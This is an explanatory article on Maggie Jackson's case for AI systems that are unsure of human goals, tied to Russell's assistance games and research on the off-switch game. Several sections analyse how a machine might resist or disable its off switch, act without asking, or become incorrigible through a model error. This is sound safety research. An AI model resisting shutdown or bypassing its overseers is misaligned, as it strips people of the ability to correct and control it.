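# Maggie Jackson on uncertainty as a virtue in AI design

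## Who Maggie Jackson is and why she values being unsure

Maggie Jackson is an American journalist who argues that engineers should build artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be unsure of what people want from them. She holds that doubt about its aims keeps a machine open to teaching and correction, while certainty may lead it to pursue those aims at people's expense.

Jackson took the idea from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, after more than two decades of writing about work, home life and concentration. According to the reference entry *Jackson, Maggie*, she reported for the Associated Press from London and Tokyo, edited on its foreign and business desks, and wrote its national workplace column from 1995 to 2001. She later wrote the column "Balancing Acts" for The Boston Globe. Her first book, *What's Happening to Home?* (2002), was about balancing work and private life in the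 information age. She followed it with *Distracted* (2008, second edition 2018) and *Uncertain* (2023), according to Bard Graduate Center's profile, *Maggie Jackson*.

### From distraction to care robots

Jackson argues in *Distracted* that the way people now live is "eroding our capacity for deep, sustained, perceptive attention". In a 2008 essay for Nieman Reports, also titled *Distracted*, she breaks attention into focus, awareness, and the planning and judgment that let a person keep hold of a goal. Her evidence that these are under strain comes partly from research on office workers by Gloria Mark, an informatics professor at the University of California, Irvine, and other researchers. They found that office workers change tasks about every three minutes. Workers need nearly 25 minutes to return to a task after an interruption, and they cause half of the interruptions themselves.

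Jackson argues that multitasking makes learning shallow. In *Distracted*, an interview that shares the book's title, Jackson (2013) concedes that people who multitask do learn. But they rely on parts of the brain that handle automatic behaviour and never digest the material well enough to apply it to new problems, though a pupil who crams this way may still get an A the next day. Jackson concludes that years of multitasking through homework are "astonishingly dangerous". She takes the point about the brain from a study she does not name in the interview, and the step from one evening's homework to years of it looks like her own extrapolation.

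By the second edition, Jackson was worried about delegation as well as interruption. In its preface, she describes people who treat AI assistants as coaches and confidantes, and who ask software to manage the attention that other software has disrupted. Her daughter's school lent every pupil a laptop, became alarmed at the distractions that followed, and installed a blocking program called Self-Control. Her daughter, who was eleven, said, "Mom, that's not really self-control!" Jackson agrees. She thinks such tools can help, but that people still have to learn to manage their own attention.

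In December 2019 Jackson wrote a New York Times essay about machines that stand in for people, titled "Would You Let a Robot Take Care of Your Mother?" Companies were building robots to befriend, advise and monitor the old, and Jackson worried that these machines feign feeling. Matthias Scheutz, a roboticist at Tufts University, told her he found it morally dubious to push a machine's social side when that side is a facade, and called it "deception technology". Jackson also worried about the relatives, and McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication for people who run homes for the elderly, highlighted her question about whether a robot pet would get a family talking or let them turn away from the hard work of supporting someone ill.

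The design guidelines Jackson cites include a "why-did-you-do-that" button, for users who want the robot to explain its behaviour, and a side-effects notice warning buyers that a social robot can interfere with relationships between people. She closes by defending the place of doubt in caregiving, the essay's first hint of the subject of her next book.

Not every reader shared her unease. In *Robots for Mom...Or Me*, a blog post written within days, Bellard (2019) granted that people trust robots too easily but accepted them anyway. Bellard's mother had lived into her mid-nineties. Her "round-the-clock" care meant scheduled checks and an answer to the call button, usually after a considerable delay. Her children lived far away, and television and radio became her most common companions. Human company may be preferable, Bellard wrote, but it is not always affordable or even possible. The charge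 of deception still stands, but the comparison changes because for many old people the alternative to a robot is being alone.

### The thesis of *Uncertain*

Jackson first planned a book on the kinds of thinking that a hurried, technological age requires, with an opening chapter on uncertainty, which she saw as a hurdle on the way to an answer. She explains in *Maggie Jackson—Uncertain*, an account for fellow science writers, that her research changed her mind and uncertainty became the subject of the whole book.

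Jackson distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that everyday speech often confuses. Aleatory uncertainty is unpredictability in the world itself, such as how a fair die will land, which more knowledge would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty is the awareness that one's own knowledge is incomplete, as when a reader meets an unfamiliar word and reaches for a dictionary. Jackson praises this awareness. Someone who is confident but wrong has a gap in knowledge but no epistemic uncertainty in her sense.

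Jackson argues that this awareness is stressful and that the stress is useful. In a 2023 opinion piece for CNN, *The surprising thing that helps you cope with change*, she explains why. People rely on expectations to get through the day. When events break one, as on the first morning of a new job or at an unannounced roadblock, pupils widen, skin sweats, and the stress hormone cortisol rises. At the same time, chemical messengers such as norepinephrine make the brain more receptive to new information and help it redirect its focus. The unease therefore comes just when people need to update their expectations. Joseph Kable, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told her that uncertainty "plays a role in setting up the brain to learn".

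Many people feel frightened when they are unsure, and frightened people do not learn well. Tami Simon, who hosted the podcast interview *Maggie Jackson* for Sounds True, told Jackson that in her own experience fear quickly overwhelms the alert state. Jackson answered that uncertainty and fear are physiologically distinct. Uncertainty arouses the brain, whereas fear begins to shut down its higher networks and puts the body into survival mode. She thinks people can learn to be unsure without becoming afraid by attending to the task instead of the outcome, and by practising on small unknowns. Researchers at Ohio State University, for instance, have asked young adults to answer the phone without checking who is calling. But she also granted that some uncertainty involves threat, as in a terminal diagnosis, and that she had seen no research on trauma and the tolerance of uncertainty.

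Reviewers liked the book. Library Journal's review of *Uncertain* praised the storytelling and judged the book useful for readers interested in psychology, management or the philosophy of science. Clarke, in *Uncertain*, an introduction to a video interview with Jackson on Authorlink, called the premise counterintuitive and a potential hard sell, but said she was convinced. A second Authorlink piece, also titled *Uncertain*, focused on Jackson's argument against expertise, that experienced minds go for a quick solution and often miss other paths. None of the three examines how well the underlying studies support her.

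### The experiment with rocks and snakes

Jackson gives the most space in the CNN piece to an experiment in which volunteers guessed where snakes were hiding. She writes that the game was most taxing when its rules changed, and that the people whose stress most closely tracked the changing uncertainty made the best predictions. Robb Rutledge, one of the researchers, told her, "You want to be most stressed by the most unpredictable situations."

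For *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans*, De Berker, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) recruited 45 healthy volunteers aged 19 to 35. On each of 320 trials, a volunteer saw one of two rocks on a screen and had about a second to predict whether there was a snake under it. Every snake came with an electric shock to the left hand. Jackson calls the shock mild, but the researchers call it painful, and they had set the current for each person near the top of a five-point pain scale. A correct prediction earned five pence but did not prevent a shock.

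If one rock hid a snake 90 per cent of the time, the other did so 10 per cent of the time. Every 26 to 38 trials, the researchers changed the odds without announcing it, using splits of 90/10, 70/30 and 50/50. Volunteers predicted correctly on 68 per cent of trials. They also rated their stress 65 times, while the team recorded skin conductance (usable for 37 people) and pupil width (for 22). Saliva tests on a subset of 20 showed that the shocks raised cortisol.

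From each person's predictions, the researchers used a learning model to estimate what that person believed at every moment, and to split the person's uncertainty into three parts. They explain the parts with football:

- **Irreducible uncertainty** covers a goalkeeper's chance slip. It corresponds to what Jackson calls aleatory uncertainty.
- **Estimation uncertainty** is not yet knowing how good a team is after a summer of new signings. It shrinks as the season goes on, and it comes closest to Jackson's epistemic kind.
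- **Volatility uncertainty** concerns how stable the whole situation is, for example how long the manager will last.

Irreducible uncertainty equals *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that a person gives to finding a snake. It peaks at 0.25 when *p* is one half and falls to 0.09 when *p* is 0.9 or 0.1.

De Berker and colleagues compared four explanations of the stress ratings: recent surprise and each of the three uncertainties. The person's current irreducible uncertainty explained the ratings best, and the analysis put at 85 per cent the probability that it was the best explanation for more people like these than any of the others. Pupil and skin measurements showed the same pattern. People felt most stressed when they believed the odds were even, and their own belief predicted their stress better than the true odds did.

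The result Jackson cares about most is that volunteers whose stress rose and fell more closely with irreducible uncertainty also predicted more accurately. The correlation was 0.37 for stress ratings and 0.62 for pupil width, though the second figure came from only 22 people. Average stress had no such relationship with performance, so the finding doesn't support the idea that more stress makes a better learner.

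Jackson reports that correlation correctly, but the study fits her thesis less well than she suggests. She writes about epistemic uncertainty, the sense that there is something to find out. In this experiment, stress most closely tracked the uncertainty that learning more cannot remove, which is greatest when the odds seem to be 50-50. Measures of not yet knowing the odds, and of how unstable the odds were, predicted the stress ratings less well. A change in the rules could well cause stress too, because someone who revises a belief from 90 per cent down to 10 passes through 50 on the way.

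The link to performance is also only a correlation. The researchers favour the explanation that well-tuned stress helps people learn, but they claim only that the data are consistent with it. It is just as possible that people who had learned the odds well were better able to feel tense at the right moments. The researchers asked nobody to welcome uncertainty, so the experiment doesn't show whether doing so helps. Every trial also carried the threat of a painful shock, so the results cannot separate the arousal of being unsure from fear, a distinction Jackson wants to maintain. The researchers decline to extend the result to chronic stress. Volunteers who reported more stress in their daily lives behaved as though the odds were less stable, a hint that long exposure to uncertainty may be harmful.

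### What a machine can be unsure of

In late 2023 Jackson extended her argument from minds to machines. In *My 3 Greatest Revelations*, an essay for the magazine Nautilus, Jackson (2023) writes that AI researchers have from the start defined intelligence as achieving one's goals. People specify an objective, and the system learns to achieve it however it can. As a remedy, she describes a machine "unsure of its aims, and therefore teachable and transparent". She had tried out an early one, a robot arm at Virginia Tech.

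"Unsure" can mean several things in a machine, and Jackson's case depends on which she means. Goal uncertainty is a system's uncertainty about what people want it to do. A household robot told to tidy a desk has it if it cannot tell whether the owner wants to keep the old newspapers. Factual uncertainty is uncertainty about the state of the world, as when a photo app cannot tell which of two sisters is in a picture. Expressed uncertainty is any signal that shows people how unsure a system is, such as a weather app's forecast of a 60 per cent chance of rain.

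A system may be unsure and give no sign of it, or it may report doubts about the facts while having none about its goal. Jackson's example in the Nautilus essay is a police robot that admits it is only 70 percent sure that a running man is the suspect, where a more confident machine would tell its human partner to shoot. The robot expresses doubt about a fact, but its goal could still be entirely fixed. A robot that was also unsure of its goal would doubt whether its partner wanted the man stopped at all, and how much risk to the people around him its partner would accept.

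## Stuart Russell's case for machines unsure of human goals

Jackson's *AI and Uncertainty*, an essay in Skeptic adapted from her book, traces Russell's idea to a winter evening in 2014. Russell, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, was on sabbatical and taking the Paris Metro to a choir rehearsal, listening to the piece he was about to practise, Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*. It struck him that the purpose of AI was "in some sense the aggregate quality of human experience". People's wishes are complicated and change, so a machine with that purpose would have to keep learning what they are. Russell concluded that designers should stop building machines as if the objective were already known.

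### The fixed objective

Giving a machine a fixed objective goes wrong when the objective omits something people care about. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats an example from a textbook Russell co-wrote, in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Russell also argues, with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", that any fixed objective gives a machine a reason to avoid shutdown, since it achieves nothing while it is off.

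Jackson explains why earlier work on uncertainty did not address this problem. By the 1980s, researchers wanted systems that could cope with an unpredictable world, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl turned to Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities as evidence comes in. A delivery robot using it might start with a 30 per cent chance that a corridor is blocked, detect a crowd, raise the figure to 80 per cent and take another route. Pearl's methods gave AI what Jackson calls "wiggle room", but only about facts. The robot changes its estimate of the corridor, but its objective is still to deliver the parcel as fast as it can.

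Attaching probabilities to goals as well would not be enough, because doubt about a goal changes what a machine does only when the machine can learn something that would settle it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that a machine that can never learn more about its reward behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average. If it gives even odds to a user wanting tea or coffee and has no way to find out which, it pursues whichever drink scores better on average.

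### Three principles and the assistance game

In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposes three principles for designing such a machine:

1. Its only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Jackson writes that the known fixed objective is gone, but only the "known" part is. The machine still has one unchanging objective, which is to serve the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that a robot that watches people in the morning should learn that they want coffee, but shouldn't come to want coffee itself. Those colleagues include Russell and Anca Dragan, the roboticist whose yielding robot arm appears in Jackson's essay.

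They turned the idea into a mathematical model, which researchers now call an assistance game. It runs as follows:

1. Chance sets the starting situation and a value θ (theta) that describes the person's preferences. The person knows θ. The machine knows only how probable each value is.
2. The person and the machine each choose an action.
3. Both score the same reward, which depends on the situation, the two actions and θ.
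4. Each observes what the other did, the machine revises its probabilities for θ, and play continues from the new situation.

A solution is a pair of strategies, one for each player, that earns the highest expected total reward. Because the players share the reward, the person gains by teaching and the machine gains by learning, although nobody programmed either behaviour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot making paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. The person moves first and can make two items. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person barely prefers paperclips, with θ at 0.51. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that began with every value of θ equally likely would learn from this only that θ is above one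 half. It would estimate θ at 0.75, the average of the remaining possibilities, and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the person gives up 0.02 by making one of each, the robot infers that the two are worth about the same and makes 50 of each, worth 50, a gain of about 4.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* applies the model to the question that most concerns Russell, whether a machine will let people turn it off. A robot is considering an action but does not know how much the person would value it. It can act at once without consulting the person, or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer by proposing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or press the switch.

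Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the person never errs, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person allows every good action and stops every bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that the robot does strictly better by deferring to a rational person, however confident it is, as long as it gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

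People do err. Let *e* be the probability that the person makes the wrong call, whichever kind of action is on offer. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e*, which comes to 6 − 10*e*. That beats acting only while *e* is below 0.4. A more confident robot has much less patience:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring beats acting while *e* is below |
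|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 − 10*e* | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10*e* | 0.01 |

In each row, the limit equals the robot's estimate of the probability that it is wrong. When the stakes are symmetrical, as here, the robot defers only to someone it expects to make fewer mistakes than itself. The calculations also assume that asking has no drawbacks. In the bottom row, deferring gains at most 0.1, so even a small delay could cancel the benefit.

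The limit can be even lower when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, imagines an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It believes the booking's value to her is between −10 and 90, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking an infallible Alice first is worth 40.5. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, the assistant does better to book without asking. It is 90 per cent sure that she wants the hotel, and a mistaken refusal would lose her 45 on average, compared with 5 for a mistaken approval.

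A constant error rate is harsh on people, who tend to be more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this kind of person too. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

σ² × *S* − |μ| × *C*

where *S* measures how strongly the person's approval responds to the action's true value, and *C* is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Doubt strengthens deference, but only in proportion to how well the person chooses. Their example of the opposite case is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch. Nor can designers simply add doubt until the machine is safe, because an underconfident machine is of little use to anyone.

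Jackson writes in the Skeptic essay that AI of this kind "likely will be open to being shut down" when it has some doubt about its course, citing "preliminary studies". The mathematics supports her condition, since a robot that gives itself a fair chance of being wrong has a reason to let people switch it off. Her "likely" is harder to justify, because the theorem is about an idealised game and does not establish how confident real machines will be or how often they will expect people to err. A machine's incentive to defer is weakest when it is confident and mistaken, which is when people most need the off switch.

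### What happens as the machine learns

A machine's confidence also grows with experience. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot that takes orders from a fallible person, infers the person's preferences from them, and does whatever it estimates will serve those preferences best. It served the person better than a robot that obeyed every order, but it obeyed less and less, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. Some of that disobedience is welcome. For example, a self-driving car should not let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

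Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, objects to Russell's approach. Suppose a machine is weighing three theories of what people want and begins to act on one of them. When its programmers reach for the off switch, the machine learns that this theory is wrong. If the other two call for very different actions, a compromise would serve both badly, and the machine may do best to shut down and leave matters to people, who know which theory is right. But it could also keep running, study people until it knows which theory is right, and then act on that theory more effectively than they could. A machine that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still unsure.

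The numbers above support the objection. A robot that disabled its switch, found out for certain whether the action was good, and only then decided would earn 6. Deferring earns 6 − 10*e*, which is less unless the person is infallible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede this limitation in their conclusion. In their game, the person's decision is the only source of information about the objective, and they accept that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then choose.

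Russell answered the objection in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The post describes a hypothetical AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and needs people only until they have told it the colour. Russell replied that such a machine is certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had given every other account of human wishes a probability of zero. A properly built machine would start with a wide range of possibilities, narrow them gradually, and ask permission along the way. He added that people might object even to the machine staying on to observe, for instance if it is blocking a railway line. Unless it were sure that people would let it stay on, it would do better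 to ask.

Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops consulting people when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He also thinks that any learning rule now available would settle on something far from human values. The crux, according to the post, is whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of people that no evidence would correct. If that is impossible, a machine that had learned everything would do what people want, and losing the off switch would matter little. Russell argues that even a machine whose final view was 0.1 per cent off would probably serve people far better than their own efforts. But an off switch is meant for cases where designers may have made a larger mistake.

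### When the model of people is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single wrong sign in a robot's code can make it harmful. In one game, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person and a safe one is worth 1, with θ equally likely to be 0 or 1. In a tenth of cases, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, so the robot computes 2 + 52θ. It then prefers the risky action whatever the value of θ, and no order from the person can change that. There is a 5 per cent chance that the error is present and θ is 1, in which case the person loses 50. This lowers the average result by 2.5, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, the person is better off without the robot.

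Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty robot calculates that ignoring it serves the person better. The robot is unsure about θ, as Russell recommends, but treats the formula containing θ as certain. Carey finds that wiring the robot to obey shutdown commands restores a positive result, averaging 0.9, until the robot finds a way to avoid the situations in which the switch works. He would rather have shutdown depend on one small, verified component than on all of the machine's beliefs being right.

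Milli and colleagues found that a robot obeys less than it should when its model leaves out something the person cares about, and more when its model includes irrelevant features. They recommend richer models, and approximations that err on the side of obedience. Their advice makes the kind of failure Carey described less likely, though a rich model could contain a sign error as easily as a poor one.

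Neth thinks the difficulty undercuts the purpose of the off-switch game. Designers turned to goal uncertainty because they could not write down human preferences correctly. Once a machine allows for misleading answers, whether it defers depends on its initial probabilities, which are presumably just as hard to get right.

### "Permanent" or "initially"

In the autumn of 2022, around the time of his exchange with Yudkowsky, Russell told Jackson that part of his Paris insight was that the machine's "state of uncertainty about human objectives is permanent". But in his principles the machine is only "initially" uncertain, and to Yudkowsky he spoke of its beliefs "gradually converging".

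The statements fit together if human preferences keep changing, because a machine could keep getting closer to knowing them without ever knowing them fully. Russell seems to have meant this, since he next told Jackson, "We are not born with fixed reward functions." In the assistance game of 2016, however, preferences stay fixed. θ is chosen at random once, at the start, and a machine that observes enough informative behaviour can learn it.

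A machine that always stayed unsure would not necessarily defer to people either. Suppose the action in the worked example still has a 0.6 chance of being good, but the person understands the matter so poorly that *e* is 0.5. Deferring is then worth 1 and acting is worth 2, so the machine acts. A machine defers when people can settle its doubts better than it can, so Jackson's case depends on people keeping that advantage as well as on machines staying unsure.

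### Research up to 2026

People may lack the advantage simply because the machine has information that they do not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, study a person who reasons perfectly but cannot see everything the machine sees. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the old or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely:

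| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best reply is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The pair do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code. Here the person benefits when the machine bypasses them, even though they are perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the person more information, or letting the two exchange limited messages, can make the machine defer less. An appendix to *Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine of Russell's kind will respect shutdown requests under four conditions, including that the machine knows what the person has observed and that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.

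Other researchers have asked whether such a machine can work at a useful scale. Earlier assistance games had about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) made one in the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A player builds a house from a plan the assistant cannot see, and the assistant has to infer what to build from the player's actions. A standard learning algorithm built almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and reduced its reward. The team had more success when they separated prediction from action. Their neural network estimates which block belongs in each place and what the player will do next, and a search procedure uses those estimates to plan.

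With a simulated player, the assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant removed the others like them. This is good evidence for Jackson's claim that an unsure machine is easier to teach, but the experiment did not test shutdown.

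Two papers from July 2026 deal with the theory. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two block shapes. A standard robot assumes that the person acts as if alone. If it initially gives the right shape probability *b*, the person's most helpful move can raise that to at most 2*b*/(1 + *b*), which is below one half whenever *b* is less than a third. A robot more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape will therefore finish that shape whatever the person does. The paper's solution is to have the robot assume that the person chooses moves to inform it. In the class of games studied, one move then reveals the goal. But the right goal must be among those the robot considers, so this does not fix Carey's robot.

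*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), also co-authored by Russell, gives the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee for repeated assistance games. Over many rounds, the average reward of the person and assistant approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would earn. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The person's preferences may change from round to round, which is closer to the permanent uncertainty Russell described to Jackson, but they may not change in response to what the assistant does. The assistant also finds out its reward after every round, which a real assistant often would not.

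These models involve one person. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) warn in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that when a machine serves several people, impossibility theorems from voting theory apply, and people may misrepresent their preferences to influence the machine in their favor.

Nothing in this research indicates that any developer trains a leading model by solving an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the dominant method for AI assistants in 2025 as training on large amounts of data, then on example answers, then on human ratings of the model's own answers. They argue that the ratings stage discourages a model from asking clarifying questions, because it rewards single replies that people like. As future work, they sketch an alternative for language models in which one model plays a user with a hidden task, the assistant questions and helps that user, and another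 model judges whether the task was completed.

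## The robots and experiments in Jackson's book and essays, 2023–2024

Jackson supports Russell's theory with examples of machines that she watched, handled or heard about from their builders. This reporting closes *Uncertain* and reappears in her May 2024 Skeptic essay, so the two texts rely on the same evidence. In her December 2023 Nautilus essay, she condenses the material into a few paragraphs and draws the boldest conclusion of the three, under the heading "Uncertainty May Save Humanity". She wrote about AI again in January 2025, in a short essay for the study *Being Human in 2035*, but that essay is about people's growing dependence on the technology.

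### The coffee mug

Dragan showed Jackson two video clips from her laboratory. In the first, a robot arm carries a coffee mug several feet above a table. A graduate student named Ellis pushes the arm down because, in the scenario, the mug is his favourite and would break if it fell from that height. The arm yields while he pushes, then springs back to its old path when he lets go. In the second, he pushes once, and the arm stays a few inches above the table for the rest of the task.

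The method behind the second clip comes from Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, which Dragan co-wrote. The robot scores each possible path by a weighted sum of features, such as the mug's height and the arm's speed. Designers choose the features, and the robot has to learn the weights, θ. It handles a correction in four steps:

1. It plans the best path under its current weights.
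2. When someone pushes, it estimates the path that person wants by spreading the effect of the push smoothly along the rest of its plan.
3. It compares the features of the two paths and adjusts its weights.
4. It plans again with the new weights and carries on.

The rule for the third step is

new θ = old θ + α × (features of the person's path − features of the robot's path)

where α is the learning rate. Suppose that height is the only feature at issue, that the robot plans to carry the mug at 0.6 metres, and that a push implies a path at 0.2 metres. With α set to 2, the weight on height changes by 2 × (0.2 − 0.6) = −0.8. The penalty on height has risen by 0.8, so the next plan runs lower. If that plan is at 0.3 metres and the person nudges it down to 0.2, the penalty rises by another 0.2. If the person leaves the arm alone, the weights stay as they are.

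Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on ten people from Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds. The arm began each task with a fault: it tilted a cup, held it too high, or carried it over a laptop. The researchers chose the right path and showed it to the participants, who had to get the arm to follow it with as little pushing as possible. Each person worked with the learning arm and with one that yielded to pressure but did not change its plan. Participants pushed the learning arm less hard and for less time, and its paths came closer to the target. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning arm's understanding of the task at 5.1 and the other arm's at 1.7.

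Jackson reports these gains accurately and quotes a participant who said the robot "seemed to quickly figure out what I cared about". She leaves out the one measure that did not improve, how easily people could predict the robot. Another participant said that after a hard enough push the robot would "seem to fall into another mode". The Nautilus essay calls unsure machines "teachable and transparent", but this experiment supports only the first description.

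The work of Bajcsy and colleagues also gives less support than it seems to for the idea that doubt made the robot teachable. Dragan told Jackson that an uncertain system dwells in "a space of possibilities". Bajcsy and colleagues start from a model of that kind, in which the robot gives a probability to every possible set of weights. But the model takes too long to solve, so they replace the probabilities with the single most probable set. The robot then acts as though its current weights were right. It does not measure its own uncertainty and never tries to gather information. Because α is constant, the hundredth push moves the weights as far as an identical first push would, so the robot stays correctable however much it has learned.

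Jackson leaves room for such shortcuts when she writes of "other equivalent mathematical capabilities". They may well be equivalent for carrying a mug. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, compared the shortcut with a more complete solution in simulations and found a negligible difference. People's clumsy pushes were a bigger problem. Someone who lowers the mug may also tilt it, which teaches the robot to tilt it too, so the team added a rule that changes only the feature the person most probably meant to correct.

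The shortcut of acting on one estimate removes a robot's incentive to defer to a human about shutdown, because it makes σ² = 0 in the off-switch formula. Losey and Marcia O'Malley put the uncertainty back in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (2018). Their robot tracks how uncertain its estimate of each preference is, tries to learn more about the uncertain ones, and avoids relying on them once the corrections stop. In tests with simulated users, it learned faster than earlier methods.

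### Armbands that show doubt

At Virginia Tech, Jackson guided a robot arm as it drew a line down a table. Inflatable bands circled the arm at its base, middle and near its end. Different bands swelled to signal uncertainty about different aspects of the task, such as the angle of the gripper. "You can actually touch the robot's uncertainty," Losey told her.

Alvarez Valdivia, Habibian and colleagues (2022) tested bands like these in two teaching experiments, reported in *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning*. In the first, ten people taught a robot arm to do cleaning tasks. The researchers had trained the arm on five expert demonstrations of each task with the opening or closing stretch removed, so it was uncertain what to do there. The band showed the arm's uncertainty as air pressure, from 1 psi (pounds per square inch) at 0 per cent to 3 psi at 100 per cent.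 In a separate test on a stationary pipe, the smallest pressure difference people could detect was about 0.23 psi, equivalent to about 11 percentage points of uncertainty on this scale.

Each participant guided the robot arm through the whole task, tried to find the stretch where the robot was uncertain, and then taught that stretch again. When participants felt the robot's uncertainty through the band on the arm, they spent less time on the second lesson than when they read it as a percentage on a screen, and the lesson reduced the uncertainty more. They were not significantly better at finding the right stretch.

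The second experiment is closer to what Jackson tried. Twelve people moved a robot arm through a mock weld while bands prompted them to attend to its height, its angle or its distance from the table's edge. The researchers randomised the order of the prompts so that nobody could anticipate them. If Jackson's demonstration ran the same way, the swelling she felt followed a randomised schedule and did not reflect what the arm had failed to learn. People finished faster when all three signals were available at every point along the arm than when they used a screen, but their demonstrations improved by about the same amount with either.

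In the Nautilus essay, Jackson writes that the Virginia Tech machine "could adapt to my needs". But the arm did not change its behaviour while someone held it in either experiment. In the first, the researchers retrained it afterwards, and in the second, they measured how well the people taught.

Jackson also saw a warehouse robot in Losey's laboratory act out many ways of stacking dishes, some "indecipherably similar". She cites no paper for this, so the observation relies on her own account. Watching the robot made her ask how much doubt a machine should show. The armband experiments do not answer this question.

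### The robot with a moral dilemma

Jackson mentions an experiment in which people judged a robot more intelligent when it expressed uncertainty about a moral dilemma in their presence. She doesn't name the researchers, but her description fits a laboratory experiment with 91 people. The humanoid robot Pepper presented a dilemma and announced its decision, either in the room or on video, sounding certain with some participants and uncertain with others. Its manner affected what people thought of the robot but not what they decided themselves, at least for that dilemma. Jackson omits the lack of effect on their decisions, which matters to her wider argument because she hopes machines that express doubt will prompt people to think.

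An online experiment was less favourable to the unsure robot. Stellmach and Lindner, in *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot*, showed 80 people a video of a robotic head that said it would push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley from killing five others. In one version it said this flatly, and in the other it looked around, paused, and said "hm, I think, I would probably". The hesitation did not improve people's view of the robot. On a five-point scale, they rated its competence at 2.81 when it was certain and 2.80 when it was not.

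The hesitant robot also attracted more blame from the 53 people who had never heard of the dilemma, with a median of 5 out of 5 compared with 3.5. The researchers looked at this group separately after the result for the whole sample narrowly missed statistical significance, so this finding calls for some caution. In a longer paper with the same title, Stellmach and Lindner (2019) reported two experiments and linked the extra blame to the uncertain robot seeming more human.

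The researchers scripted the robots' expressions of doubt, so their experiments measure how people react to a machine that sounds unsure. The results would have been the same whether or not the machine had any reason to be unsure.

### From antibiotics to "Scientist AI"

Jackson's main example outside robotics is the Generative Flow Network (GFlowNet), a type of model that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others developed at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. In *Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets*, Jain, Bengio and colleagues (2022) used one to look for peptides, small proteins that might become antibiotics. A GFlowNet proposes each candidate with a probability proportional to its score, whereas many search programs look for the single highest-scoring candidate. If three peptides score 6, 3 and 1, a GFlowNet proposes them 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time.

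This variety helps because early tests are unreliable. A typical antibiotic search screens about a million candidates by computer, tests a thousand on bacteria and ten in mice, and takes one to human trials. Candidates that are alike may all fail for the same reason. Jain and colleagues therefore pair the GFlowNet with a second model that predicts each peptide's score and estimates how far off the prediction might be. They favour peptides whose predicted scores are high or uncertain, have a batch of them scored, retrain both models on the results, and repeat.

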